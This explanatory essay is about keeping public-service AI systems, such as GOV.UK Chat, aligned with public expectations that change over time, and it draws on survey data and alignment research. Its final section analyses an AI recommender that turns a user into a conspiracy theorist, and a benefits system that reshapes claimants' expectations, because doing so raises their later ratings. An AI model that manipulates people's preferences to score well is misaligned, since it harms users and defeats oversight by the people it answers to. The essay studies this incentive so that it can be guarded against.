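# Keeping long-running public-service AI systems aligned with changing public expectations

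## Public AI systems that run for years, and why their target moves

A public-service AI system is software that a public body uses to inform people, rank them or decide their cases, and that relies at least partly on a model trained on data. Such a system can run for many years, during which people may come to want fuller explanations, object to a use of their data that nobody minded at the start, or think that a different group should have priority. The system keeps working to the old standard unless somebody changes it.

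AI alignment is the field that deals with this kind of mismatch. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the technical project of getting an AI system to act reliably in line with the values of one or more people. The paper also calls "values" a notoriously imprecise word, so some narrower terms are useful.

A preference is one person's ranking of options at one time. For example, a claimant might rather wait for a caseworker than get an instant automated reply. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow, such as first come, first served. Public expectations are people's beliefs about what a public system should do and how it should treat them. They differ from predictions, because someone can believe that a benefits office should reply within a week and be fairly sure that it will take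 two months.

A system's value specification is the part that defines what counts as a good result. It may be a formula, a threshold, a written statement of principles, or a reward model, which is trained on people's choices to score outputs as those people would. The lag is the gap between the values the system acts on and the values the public holds now.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that answers questions about British government services. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the government website GOV.UK, built the first prototype in July 2023 using an OpenAI model. GDS tested it with colleagues, then with a dozen users, then with 1,000 invited users. Nearly 70% of the 157 people in the follow-up survey found the answers useful, but accuracy fell short of what a government site needs, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

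*We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (Dub and Davey, 2024) announced a larger web pilot for November 2024, which drew 10,136 users who asked 23,838 questions. A second pilot in 2025 put the chatbot into the GOV.UK phone app for 641 people over four weeks. During this period, the Government Digital Service (GDS) switched from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's Claude. The share of answers rated accurate rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

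The Government Digital Service (GDS) switched the chatbot on for all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, without advertising it, and launched it officially on 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had used it by then. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) puts the app's registered users that month at 563,000, so fewer than one in fifty had tried the chatbot. In August 2026 GDS still called it experimental. GDS had planned to begin tests on the website later in the year.

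GOV.UK Chat draws only on guidance that departments publish on GOV.UK. The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), puts this guidance at more than 80,000 pages. *DSIT*, the transparency record that the Government Digital Service (GDS) published in October 2025, puts it at about 100,000, out of more than 700,000 pages on the whole site. GDS also wrote there that the tool neither makes nor assists decisions. The chatbot does not grant or remove benefits by scoring people, it does not try to give advice, and the helplines stay open.

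These limits do not make the chatbot neutral. If a parent asks about help with a new baby and the answer omits funded childcare, the parent may never apply for it. The limits may also change. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes experiments that would let the chatbot act for users as well as answer their questions, starting with simple transactions. People who are comfortable with a chatbot explaining a form may feel differently about it submitting the form for them.

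### Where the values sit

A question to GOV.UK Chat passes through several stages, and somebody has decided what counts as a good result at each one. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and the transparency record together describe the sequence.

First, a coded filter rejects any question that contains a phone number, an email address or a card number. A language model then sorts the question by type: a greeting, a request for advice, or something the guidance can answer. The type determines the kind of reply, and requests for advice are redirected. The system then searches for passages close in meaning to the question and adjusts their ranking by document type. Claude writes an answer under instructions to use only GOV.UK guidance and follow GOV.UK style. Finally, a language model checks the draft for tone, quality and stray advice, and the user sees it only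 if it passes.

GDS decides whether a new version is an improvement by using six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and "reputational safety", and a set of sample questions, each with an "ideal answer". Its most consequential judgement may be to put accuracy ahead of speed, which is not part of any formula. As a result, answers take 10.7 seconds on average, although satisfaction rose in trials that simulated faster replies.

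| Where values sit | In GOV.UK Chat | What makes it go stale | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The material from which Anthropic trained Claude | Attitudes move on after the collection date | Hardly at all, until a new model answers differently |
| Objective | The six criteria and the ideal answers | People come to want something that no criterion measures | Not from the scores |
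| Weights and thresholds | The ranking of document types in the search | Some kinds of document gain or lose importance | Rarely, since users do not see the pages that ranked too low |
| Coded rules | The filter for personal data | People come to want a service that knows their case | From rejected questions and complaints |
| Written principles | The instructions to Claude and the limit on advice | People come to think that government should advise | From logs of refused requests, if staff look for a pattern |
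| Source documents | Published guidance | Law or policy changes | Quickly, if the department corrects the page |

Source documents are the best protected against going out of date. GOV.UK's publishing software sends every new or revised page to the chatbot's search index, so the chatbot can use new childcare rules as soon as a department updates the page. If the department forgets, the chatbot repeats the old rule, but someone will probably notice the error and report it.

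The ideal answers are riskier because they can go out of date along with the system they test. Suppose people come to think a government chatbot should tell them which of two benefits suits them better. An ideal answer written in 2025 lists both and recommends neither. The chatbot does the same, so its score stays at 90%.

The outside model has a similar weakness. GDS does not train Claude, and it built the system so it can swap in newer models as they appear. Each swap brings in Anthropic's judgements about tone, caution and emphasis. GDS watches for changes that affect performance, but it measures performance with the same criteria and ideal answers.

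A public system's behavior can also change within days. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026, and at first it contradicted President Trump on matters such as the 2020 election. By 1 October it had stopped answering certain political questions, which led to speculation that the administration had interfered, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Users could see that the answers had changed, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether the cause was the instructions, a filter or the model.

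Systems that rank people or share out something scarce are easier to inspect in this respect. When a donor organ becomes available, matching software gives each patient on the waiting list a score, typically a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{urgency} + w_2 \times \text{expected benefit} + \dots$$

Suppose two patients need the same organ. Anna scores 0.9 for urgency and 0.4 for expected benefit, while Ben scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, Anna gets the organ, by 0.65 to 0.60. If the weights change to 0.4 for urgency and 0.6 for benefit, Ben gets it, by 0.62 to 0.60. The value judgement is a pair of numbers that anyone can read, dispute and change. It still becomes outdated if nobody reviews it, and an error does far more harm than a poor answer from a chatbot. But it is easier for a critic to locate than the balance between caution and helpfulness in GOV.UK Chat, which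 is spread over a sorting step, a set of instructions, a final check and a model that another company trained.

### The assumption that preferences stay fixed

Much of the technical work on alignment treats the collection of preferences as something to do once. In the common method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the system to score well on the reward model. The usual link between choices and values is a formula called Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out:

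$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The chance that a person picks option *c* grows with its expected utility *U*, meaning how much the person values it. The number β measures how consistent people are. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they pick the best option more reliably. The formula has no variable for the date.

Suppose 73% of people prefer a short answer with a link over a long, complete one. With β set to 1, the formula gives the short answer a lead of about 1 unit of utility. If only 27% prefer the short answer some years later, the true lead is about −1. A system that still uses the old reward model keeps writing short answers, which about a quarter of its users prefer. Adding new data does not fix this by itself. If the developers pool equal numbers of old and new comparisons, the average is 50%, the lead is zero, and the model represents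 the public as indifferent, even though a large majority favored one answer at each date.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this practice treats preferences as "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial", meaning that they do not change over time, cover every pair of options, and do not depend on the setting or on other people. They would align a system with standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in it has negotiated and agreed on. This fits a public service better than adding up individual preferences, and it is one reason to take public expectations as the target. But such an agreement can also go out of date, because one made in 2026 reflects what people thought in 2026.

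Assuming that people's preferences stay fixed does little harm in a product that its maker replaces after six months, but the assumption breaks down over ten years of public service. By then, some of the people the developers asked have died or moved away, the rest have changed their minds on some things, and children have become adult users. The service may also have taken on work that the developers never asked about.

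The surrounding technology changes too. GDS opened its launch announcement by saying that people's expectations of digital services are changing, and cited figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which 54% of adults said they used AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. Because these figures measure use, they don't show that these people also think government should offer a chatbot, though that is a plausible inference.

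The pilots provide more direct but inconclusive evidence about whether expectations changed. Just under 65% of users were satisfied in the 2023 experiment and 64% in the 2025 app pilot, although the later version ran on a much newer model and GDS had spent two years improving it. Users may have come to expect more of a chatbot by then. But the app survey had only 45 responses, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and the two groups of users were different, so expectations could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

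### Three methods, and a target that the system can move

Re-consultation means periodically consulting a new sample of the public and revising the value specification based on the results. For instance, a body that allocates organs could hold a new consultation every few years and reset its weights.

Legislative anchoring means taking the value specification from the law in force and updating it when the law changes. This leaves the legislature to decide whose view counts, and the specification can change only as fast as the legislature changes the law.

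Continual feedback means adjusting a running system using ratings, complaints, appeals and usage data as they come in. Adjustments can follow within days, but the feedback comes mainly from people who use the service and bother to respond.

All of these methods depend on people who live with the system, and the system may have shaped what they want. In the Government Digital Service's (GDS) 2023 experiment, some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name, an early sign of how much influence an official chatbot can have. The app now shows new users three screens about what the chatbot is for, its mistakes and its use of their data. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes the aim of the design as setting appropriate expectations. This is honest practice, and the expectations are mostly predictions about what the tool can and cannot do.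 But these predictions may become standards. People who have only ever known a government chatbot that declines to advise could come to think that it should decline. A survey would then show that the public is content with the limit, and GDS would have no reason to revisit it.

Influence here means the difference between the expectations people hold with the system and those they would have held without it. Influence can be beneficial, since people can learn from a good service that they were entitled to ask for more. The danger is lock-in, where a set of values persists because the system that embodies it keeps reinforcing it.

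A system's influence on public expectations is hard to measure because we can only estimate what people would expect if the system had never arrived, which is called the unexposed baseline. A good estimate is still possible for GOV.UK Chat. The app had passed 600,000 downloads by July 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* (2026), in a country of nearly 70 million people. Most of them have never asked the chatbot a question, so a survey could still ask them what they think it should do.

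## How public expectations change, and how to tell change from noise

A public body can keep its system aligned with public expectations only if it knows when those expectations have changed. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which are easy to misread. A figure can rise between two surveys because people changed their minds, because different people answered, because people understood the question differently the second time, or by chance.

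### Five kinds of value change

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel set out a taxonomy in *Design for Value Change* (2018). Values here are broad standards, such as privacy or fairness, by which people judge whether something is good. Van de Poel distinguishes five ways in which they can change after engineers have designed a technology, and also suggests design features that help a system cope. In a public service, the five might look like this:

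| Kind of change | Example | Would a repeated survey question catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Once software decides claims, people come to prize decisions that a machine can explain | No, because nobody has written the question yet |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | People who already cared about the environment start asking how much electricity a government chatbot uses | Only after someone adds it to the list of answers |
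| Priorities shift between values | People who wanted benefit claims decided fast now put accuracy first | Yes, if the question makes them choose |
| People understand a value differently | Fairness used to mean the same rule for everyone, and now means allowing for circumstances | Probably not, because the wording stays the same while the meaning moves |
| People want a value put into practice differently | Human oversight used to mean that an official signed off a batch of decisions, and now means that one reads every refusal | Yes, if the question names the practice |

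Different kinds of change also need different repairs. If priorities shift, the staff who run an organ-matching formula can raise one weight and lower another, but if a new value emerges, the formula has no weight for it. A change of meaning is the easiest to miss, since a benefits office could score well on its own fairness checklist for years after claimants had started using "fairness" to mean something else.

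### Three reasons why an average moves

The most obvious reason public expectations change is that individuals change their minds. Someone who liked the idea of automated benefit decisions might turn against it after a bad experience, or after reading about someone else's. The deployed system may therefore have caused the change, but comparing average opinion at two points in time cannot show whether it did.

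An average can also move when nobody changes their mind, because younger people replace older ones. If a share *r* of the adults in a population of constant size leaves between two surveys and newcomers take their place, the change in support is:

$$\Delta = (1-r)\times(\text{change among those who stay}) + r\times(\text{newcomers' support} - \text{leavers' support})$$

Suppose that 15% of adults are new after ten years, and that 60% of the newcomers support a policy, compared with 30% of the people they replaced. Support rises by 4.5 points even if nobody else changes their mind. Replacement changes opinion slowly. If 5% of adults are new after two years, it can move support by at most 5 points, and only if all the newcomers disagree with all the people they replaced.

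Differences between age groups do not prove that generational replacement is changing public opinion. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), which reports the first wave of a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, found that 43% of people aged 18 to 24 thought the companies developing AI should be responsible for its safe use, against 17% of those over 55. The national average will drift towards the younger group's opinion if they keep it, but will stay where it is if they adopt their parents' opinion as they age. A similar age pattern appeared two years later, which fits both explanations. Researchers could distinguish between them by comparing people aged 18 to 24 in 2022 with people aged 28 to 34 in 2032, who belong to the same generation.

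The third reason is that new technology raises new questions. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the fieldwork for that survey began, so the questionnaire did not cover general-purpose chatbots. By late 2024, 61% of British adults had heard of the language models behind them and 40% had used one. Their opinions had not shifted, because most of them had no earlier opinion.

An old technology can also be new to the public if people don't see it at work. Only 19% of people in the 2022 survey had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Most of the others first heard of it in the questionnaire and formed an opinion on the spot. A benefits agency can learn something about first reactions from such opinions, but they may change quickly once people deal with a real system.

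### How large a gap can chance produce?

Suppose a department asks 1,000 randomly chosen adults whether they support automated decisions on benefit claims, and 44% do. Two years later it asks a fresh 1,000, and 50% do. Each figure would have come out a little differently with another sample, and the standard error measures the typical size of that wobble. For the difference between two independent samples it is:

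$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.44\times0.56}{1000}+\frac{0.50\times0.50}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

The standard error of the rise is 2.2 percentage points, so the rise of 6 points is about 2.7 standard errors. If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about 7 times in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is 1.6 to 10.4 points.

The department can conclude that support has very probably risen among the people it sampled from, but it doesn't know precisely by how much. It can't announce that half the public is now in favour, because the second figure alone has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. It also can't tell which of the three reasons explains the rise, or whether support will still be at 50% next year.

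Even the modest conclusion depends on conditions that real surveys rarely meet. The formula assumes a simple random sample, but pollsters usually give extra weight to answers from groups who seldom respond, which increases the standard error. If weighting doubles the variance, the interval widens to between −0.2 and 12.2 points, which includes no change. Asking more questions also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the department asked 20 unrelated questions and reported the one that moved most, it would have a 13% chance of finding at least one gap this unlikely when nothing had changed.

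Officials can also overlook a slow change. When support is near 50%, a gap of less than about 4.4 points between two surveys of 1,000 people each can't be reliably distinguished from chance. If support moves by a point a year, it takes more than four years to pass that threshold, and an official who compares each survey only with the one before will keep concluding that nothing has changed. Surveying 5,000 people each time lowers the threshold to about 2 points. Fitting a trend line through all the surveys also helps.

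### What the British surveys found

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, have surveyed public attitudes to AI twice. The first wave reached 4,010 adults in Great Britain in November and December 2022 and covered 17 uses of AI. The second wave, reported in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, reached 3,513 adults across the United Kingdom between 25 October and 24 November 2024. It covered eight uses, six of them also in the first wave.

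| Share of adults who | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Are concerned about AI that assesses welfare eligibility | 44% | 59% |
| Are concerned about driverless cars | 72% | 75% |
| See a benefit in facial recognition for policing | 86% | 91% |
| See a benefit in AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan | 88% | 86% |
| Worry about their personal information when AI assesses welfare eligibility | 19% | 33% |
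| Would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it | 62% | 72% |
| Would be more comfortable if they could appeal against its decisions | 59% | 65% |

The researchers also subtracted each person's level of concern from the benefit they saw to get a net score between −3 and +3. By this measure, none of the six uses surveyed more than once gained acceptance. AI for cancer scans kept the highest score but fell from 1.58 to 1.34. More people saw a benefit in facial recognition in policing, but concern also grew, so its score fell from 1.23 to 1.17. Loan assessment fell but stayed positive. Robotic care assistants went from a positive score to −0.07, and welfare assessment went from an even balance to a negative score. Driverless cars were already below zero and fell further.

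The 15-point rise in concern about welfare assessment is the largest change that bears directly on a public service. About half of the first sample answered that question, which gives a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. The rise is more than ten times as large, so chance can't explain it. Generational replacement could account for only a fraction of it.

The two surveys also drew on different panels, though, and only the second included Northern Ireland. The later survey's definition of AI added that such systems can generate text, images, music or videos. The 2022 survey questioned each person on nine uses of AI, while the 2024 survey questioned everyone on all eight of its uses, including chatbots for mental health. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls its comparisons "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence of changes over time".

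Comparing the uses with each other gets more out of such data. If the new panel simply contained more worried people, concern should have risen by a similar amount for every use. Concern about driverless cars rose by only 3 points, so a general difference between the panels is unlikely to explain the whole 15-point rise. This isn't proof, because driverless cars started at 72% and had less room to rise, but a real change in opinion is the best explanation.

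The reason for the change is less clear. Awareness of welfare assessment by AI did not grow (19% had heard of it in 2022 and 18% in 2024), so few people can have turned against these systems because of what they had seen of them. A general loss of enthusiasm for AI seems more likely. *The British reserve*, by the polling company Ipsos, reports that the share of Britons who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, which would fit this explanation. A benefits agency would probably be wrong to treat the 15-point change as a judgment of its own software.

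The figures for driverless cars show that a small change can support opposite conclusions. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that concern rose significantly for every use of AI that the survey asked about again. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, from the research centre that carried out the 2024 fieldwork, lists driverless cars as the exception. The 3-point rise is about 2.4 standard errors under simple random sampling, but weighting could easily push it below 2, so both readings are defensible.

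Political differences between the samples could also distort a comparison. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, analysed the 2024 answers by political outlook. The third of people furthest to the left gave welfare assessment a net score of −0.6, and the third furthest to the right gave it +0.2. Moving a tenth of the whole sample from the right-wing group to the left-wing group would lower the average by only 0.08. A shift like that could explain the slight fall in the score for facial recognition, where the gap between left and right is nearly as wide, but it could hardly explain the fall of 0.24 for cancer scans, where the two groups differ by 0.1. Support for regulation was equally high on the left and the right, so political differences between the samples are less likely to explain its rise from 62% to 72%.

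### The government's tracker and its traps

The British government has its own survey series, with more waves. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) and its successor interviewed between 4,200 and 5,000 adults online each time, in late 2021, mid-2022, August 2023 and the summer of 2024. They added telephone interviews with people who rarely go online, about 200 in each of the first three waves. The science ministry (DSIT) published the fourth and newest wave as *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024).

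CDEI's *The tide is changing* (2023) reports that between 2022 and 2023 the share of people who had heard of AI rose from 89% to 95%, and the share who could explain it at least partly rose from 56% to 66%. This makes answers from the two years harder to compare, because people asked about "AI" in 2023 had different things in mind from those asked in 2022.

Trust in "the Government" to act in people's best interest is a clearer example of the same problem. It rose from 31% in August 2023 to 38% in the summer of 2024, a difference of about seven standard errors. But Britain had a Conservative government during the earlier interviews and a Labour one during the later ones, so people may have been judging different ministers by the same standard.

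News can cause real but short-lived changes in public attitudes. In August 2023 the police in Northern Ireland accidentally released data about their own staff, just as fieldwork for the third wave of the survey was starting. Among people who remembered a recent news story about data, 36% named a breach or leak. A year later, 17% did. DSIT notes that concern about breaches had risen along with the coverage. An agency that rewrote its privacy rules based only on the 2023 figures would have mistaken a temporary peak for a trend. It takes at least three surveys to distinguish a peak from a trend, and three are often enough.

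The way analysts group answers can also make opinion appear to change. CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, a summary of the 2023 wave, reports that 14% of people expected AI to be good for society. The report on the 2024 wave puts the share at around four in ten. The share is unlikely to have nearly tripled in a year when other surveys recorded growing concern. In 2023 CDEI counted only scores of 8 to 10 as positive and put scores of 4 to 7, given by 58% of the sample, in a middle group. Counting 6 and 7 as positive would move many of those people into the positive group even if nobody changed their answer. Comparing the waves requires the full distribution of scores.

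The ministry has since started a much larger survey, the Public Engagement Survey, which collected 30,698 usable responses between November 2025 and March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). This was its first year, so there is no trend yet. But the survey does cover what government should do: 80% of respondents agreed that legislation is needed to make AI systems safer, and 78% agreed that it is needed to make their development more transparent.

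### What people want and what they foresee

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) draws on a 2025 survey across OECD member countries, most of them rich democracies. Respondents said how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six things, a kind of question that is rarer than it should be. On average, 43% were confident of better-tailored services and 42% of lower costs. Fewer were confident of human oversight in critical areas (37%), fair treatment (35%), transparency (34%) and protection of personal information (32%). Overall, 35% were not confident of any of the six, and in the United Kingdom that share exceeded 40%.

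The OECD calls these six outcomes expectations, but respondents are predicting what will happen. If confidence in data protection fell from 32% to 25% in the next survey, the cause could be a few scandals rather than a change in what people think they are owed. In that case, an agency should improve its security but would have no reason to revise its value specification.

The question was new in 2025, so the results are a baseline. They can't extend the British series, which asked about benefit and concern on different scales. The British questions have a similar weakness, because concern about welfare assessment mixes a standard (a person should decide) with a forecast (the software will make mistakes). Questions about laws, appeals and explanations measure public expectations more directly. In 2024, 62% of people thought an AI decision should always come with an explanation, and the Ada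 Lovelace Institute found little change since 2022 in the preference for explanation over accuracy. Concern about particular uses grew in those two years, while at least one underlying standard stayed fairly steady.

These problems are hard to fix without creating others. *How do people feel about AI?*, a set of slides on the two waves by Modhvadia, one of the researchers, lists the difficulty of tracking attitudes while staying timely among its lessons. Researchers have to change a questionnaire to cover new developments such as language models, but answers to the changed questions can't be compared with those from earlier waves. The usual compromise is to keep a fixed core of questions and rotate the rest.

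### How often people contradict themselves

These surveys all took a fresh sample each time, so they can't show whether any particular person changed their mind. That requires asking the same person the same question again. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) did this with decisions about who should get a kidney.

In each comparison, participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available organ. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, years of life the transplant would add, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. A session contained 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the position of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. In two of the six, seven facts favoured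 one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two facts favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the hardest two, four facts favoured each patient.

The researchers invited people to five sessions with gaps of up to three days. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results cover the 404 of them who completed at least three valid sessions, including 132 who completed all five.

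Response stability is the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a repeated scenario. Someone who saw a scenario ten times and chose Patient A eight times scores 0.8. On average, people departed from their more frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so only about 35% of the time, so 20% is more than half the rate that random answers would produce.

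The contradictions were more common when a person found the choice difficult, when they weighed many facts instead of relying on one or two, and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer.

Keswani and colleagues also asked whether people's way of deciding had changed. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is the agreement between them, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce:

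$$MS = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If the two models agree on 85% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7. Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

The researchers split the participants into stable and unstable at the median of each measure. The 147 people who were stable on both measures, and the 49 who were stable only in their responses, came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. The 55 who were unstable only in their responses kept weighing many facts. The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures, and the importance they gave to each fact shifted considerably from one session to the next.

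These differences affected how well AI could predict people's choices. For models trained on one person's answers, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everybody's answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model did worse than the individual ones in every group. The researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For three of the four possible training sessions, errors in the least stable group increased with time. For the fourth, the result fell just short of statistical significance.

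### Separating change from noise in one person

Most of this instability may be noise. If somebody gives two different answers to the same question within 22 minutes, their values have hardly changed. Inconsistency within a session therefore gives a baseline for noise, and only the extra inconsistency between sessions can count as change. The response stability score combines both kinds of inconsistency, so the 6% to 20% is an upper limit on how much people changed their minds.

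Model stability has a similar problem, because a model fitted to 60 inconsistent answers will differ from one fitted to another 60 even if the person hasn't changed. Noise would also produce high error rates in the unstable group, since random answers can't be predicted. Effects that grow with time are better evidence of real change, because pure noise would be as large after two days as after eight. The weak fall in model stability and the rising prediction errors in the least stable group both meet that test, but even these could come from boredom or fatigue. People who rely on fewer facts by the fifth session may have worked out what matters to them, or may want to finish. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons. Establishing that a change is real also doesn't settle whether a system should follow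 it.

This noise matters much less in a survey of the whole public than when a system learns from individuals or researchers follow the same people over time. In a survey, people who waver in one direction largely cancel out those who waver in the other, and the standard error for a random sample already allows for the remainder. In a panel study, if a tenth of the participants switch from yes to no and another tenth from no to yes, the average stays the same, but an analyst could mistake the switching for a sign that public opinion is changing.

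The study also covers a very short time. Participants who finished all five sessions took about eight days on average, and the sessions spread over two weeks at most. In that time, no generation replaced another, no law changed, and nobody lived with the consequences of an allocation rule. The participants were also members of the public judging imaginary patients. Multiplying the drift over eight days would not give a sound estimate for eight years, because fatigue and practice may have caused much of the short-term drift, while events, experience and new technology would drive long-term change. The change over eight years could be far larger or, on a question where people hold firm convictions, close to zero.

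A study that could distinguish change in public expectations from noise would ask the same people the same core questions every year, repeating some within each sitting. It would also need to recruit new adults as they came of age and ask everyone for reasons as well as choices. Differences between a person's answers to a repeated question in the same sitting would measure the noise. Returning participants' answers would show who had changed their mind, and the recruits' answers would show how much generational replacement had added to the change.

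## Whose judgement counts when preferences change

Suppose a benefits office replaces most of its caseworkers with an AI system. At the start, claimants want a person to decide their case. Ten years later, most are content with the software, and the younger ones have never known anything else. The office could follow the preferences the public had at the start, the ones it has now, or the ones it will have once everyone is used to the system. It could also follow the preferences the public would have had if the system had never been introduced. The office would have to act differently depending on which preferences it followed, and more accurate surveys wouldn't help it choose.

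Keswani and colleagues found that people change their answers about who should get a kidney, and ask whether AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither. They say it depends on whether the person has adopted new values or the change is arbitrary. This doesn't address new, stable values that the system itself produced. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only test, it cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

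### A model in which the judge can change

Engineers often describe a system that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The reward function never changes, so the same standard always applies.

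Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

*S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions, as before. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" a person can be in. A cognitive state θ is everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge an action, including their values, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>. The transition rule *T* gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, so an action can change the cognitive state of the person judging it.

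Each reward function can also score actions the system takes while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a claimant who has got used to automated decisions may now judge the office's earlier actions differently than they did at the time. If no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and the mathematics alone doesn't determine what the system should do.

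To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare the system with an inaction policy, π<sub>noop</sub>, under which it does nothing at every step. The way a person's reward function would develop under that policy is its natural evolution. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of that development over the *H* steps of the problem:

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

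An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences people. This influence can occur without anyone intending it. For example, a chatbot's limit on advice could change what people expect even if the limit's only purpose were legal caution.

The model's natural evolution corresponds to the unexposed baseline. The formula shows only whether the system influences preferences, but a public body also needs to know by how much. If 60% of people accept automated refusals and 45% would have accepted them without the system, the influence is 15 percentage points.

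It's also unclear what "doing nothing" means for a public service. Without GOV.UK Chat, some people would search the website, some would ring a helpline and some would ask a commercial chatbot, and each would shape their expectations too. Researchers who study social media have the same difficulty. According to Carroll and colleagues, these researchers have compared ranking algorithms with newest-first feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all, and still disagree about which comparison is right. A public body would do well to state its baseline before deployment, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the one that makes the system's influence look small.

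### Why satisfaction at every moment favours influence

In the main example by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his original outlook. His scores for the two actions depend on which Bob is judging:

| Judge | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
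|---|---|---|
| Bob as he started | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system aims to maximize Bob's total satisfaction, with each step judged by his preferences at that step. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 10 each time, for a total of 100. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. Over *H* steps the totals are 10*H* and 100*H* − 200, so influencing Bob scores higher whenever there are at least three steps. Judged by his initial preferences, the ten steps of conspiracy theories would score −1,000.

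The system in this example doesn't need to deceive anybody about Bob's satisfaction, which he reports accurately throughout. It accepts a period of strong dissatisfaction because Bob will be easier to satisfy afterwards. A benefits office that tuned its software to maximise the total of claimants' ratings over a five-year contract would have the same incentive. It could withdraw its caseworkers, accept bad ratings in the first year, and then get good ratings from people who no longer expected to speak to anyone.

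Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for problems with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the person's average long-run satisfaction would be higher after the change than the best average achievable without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change. This depends on how far ahead the system optimises, which can be much shorter than how long it runs. For example, a chatbot that stays in service for ten years but optimises only its next answer has a planning horizon of one step.

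A short horizon is only a partial protection, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets the click now but loses the site its readers' trust later, and a system has to plan further ahead to account for that loss. A longer horizon discourages such tricks but also lets the system benefit from slower influence, so no single length is safe for every service.

Bob's much greater happiness afterwards justifies turning him into a conspiracy theorist only if a person's good over time is the sum of their satisfaction at each moment, and a score of 100 means the same from Bob before and after the change. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Bob could also exaggerate his scores strategically. If the original Bob knew how the system would use them, he could raise his objection from −100 to −10,000, and Bob the conspiracy theorist could respond with an even larger score in favour.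 Organised groups that answer a public consultation can exaggerate in the same way.

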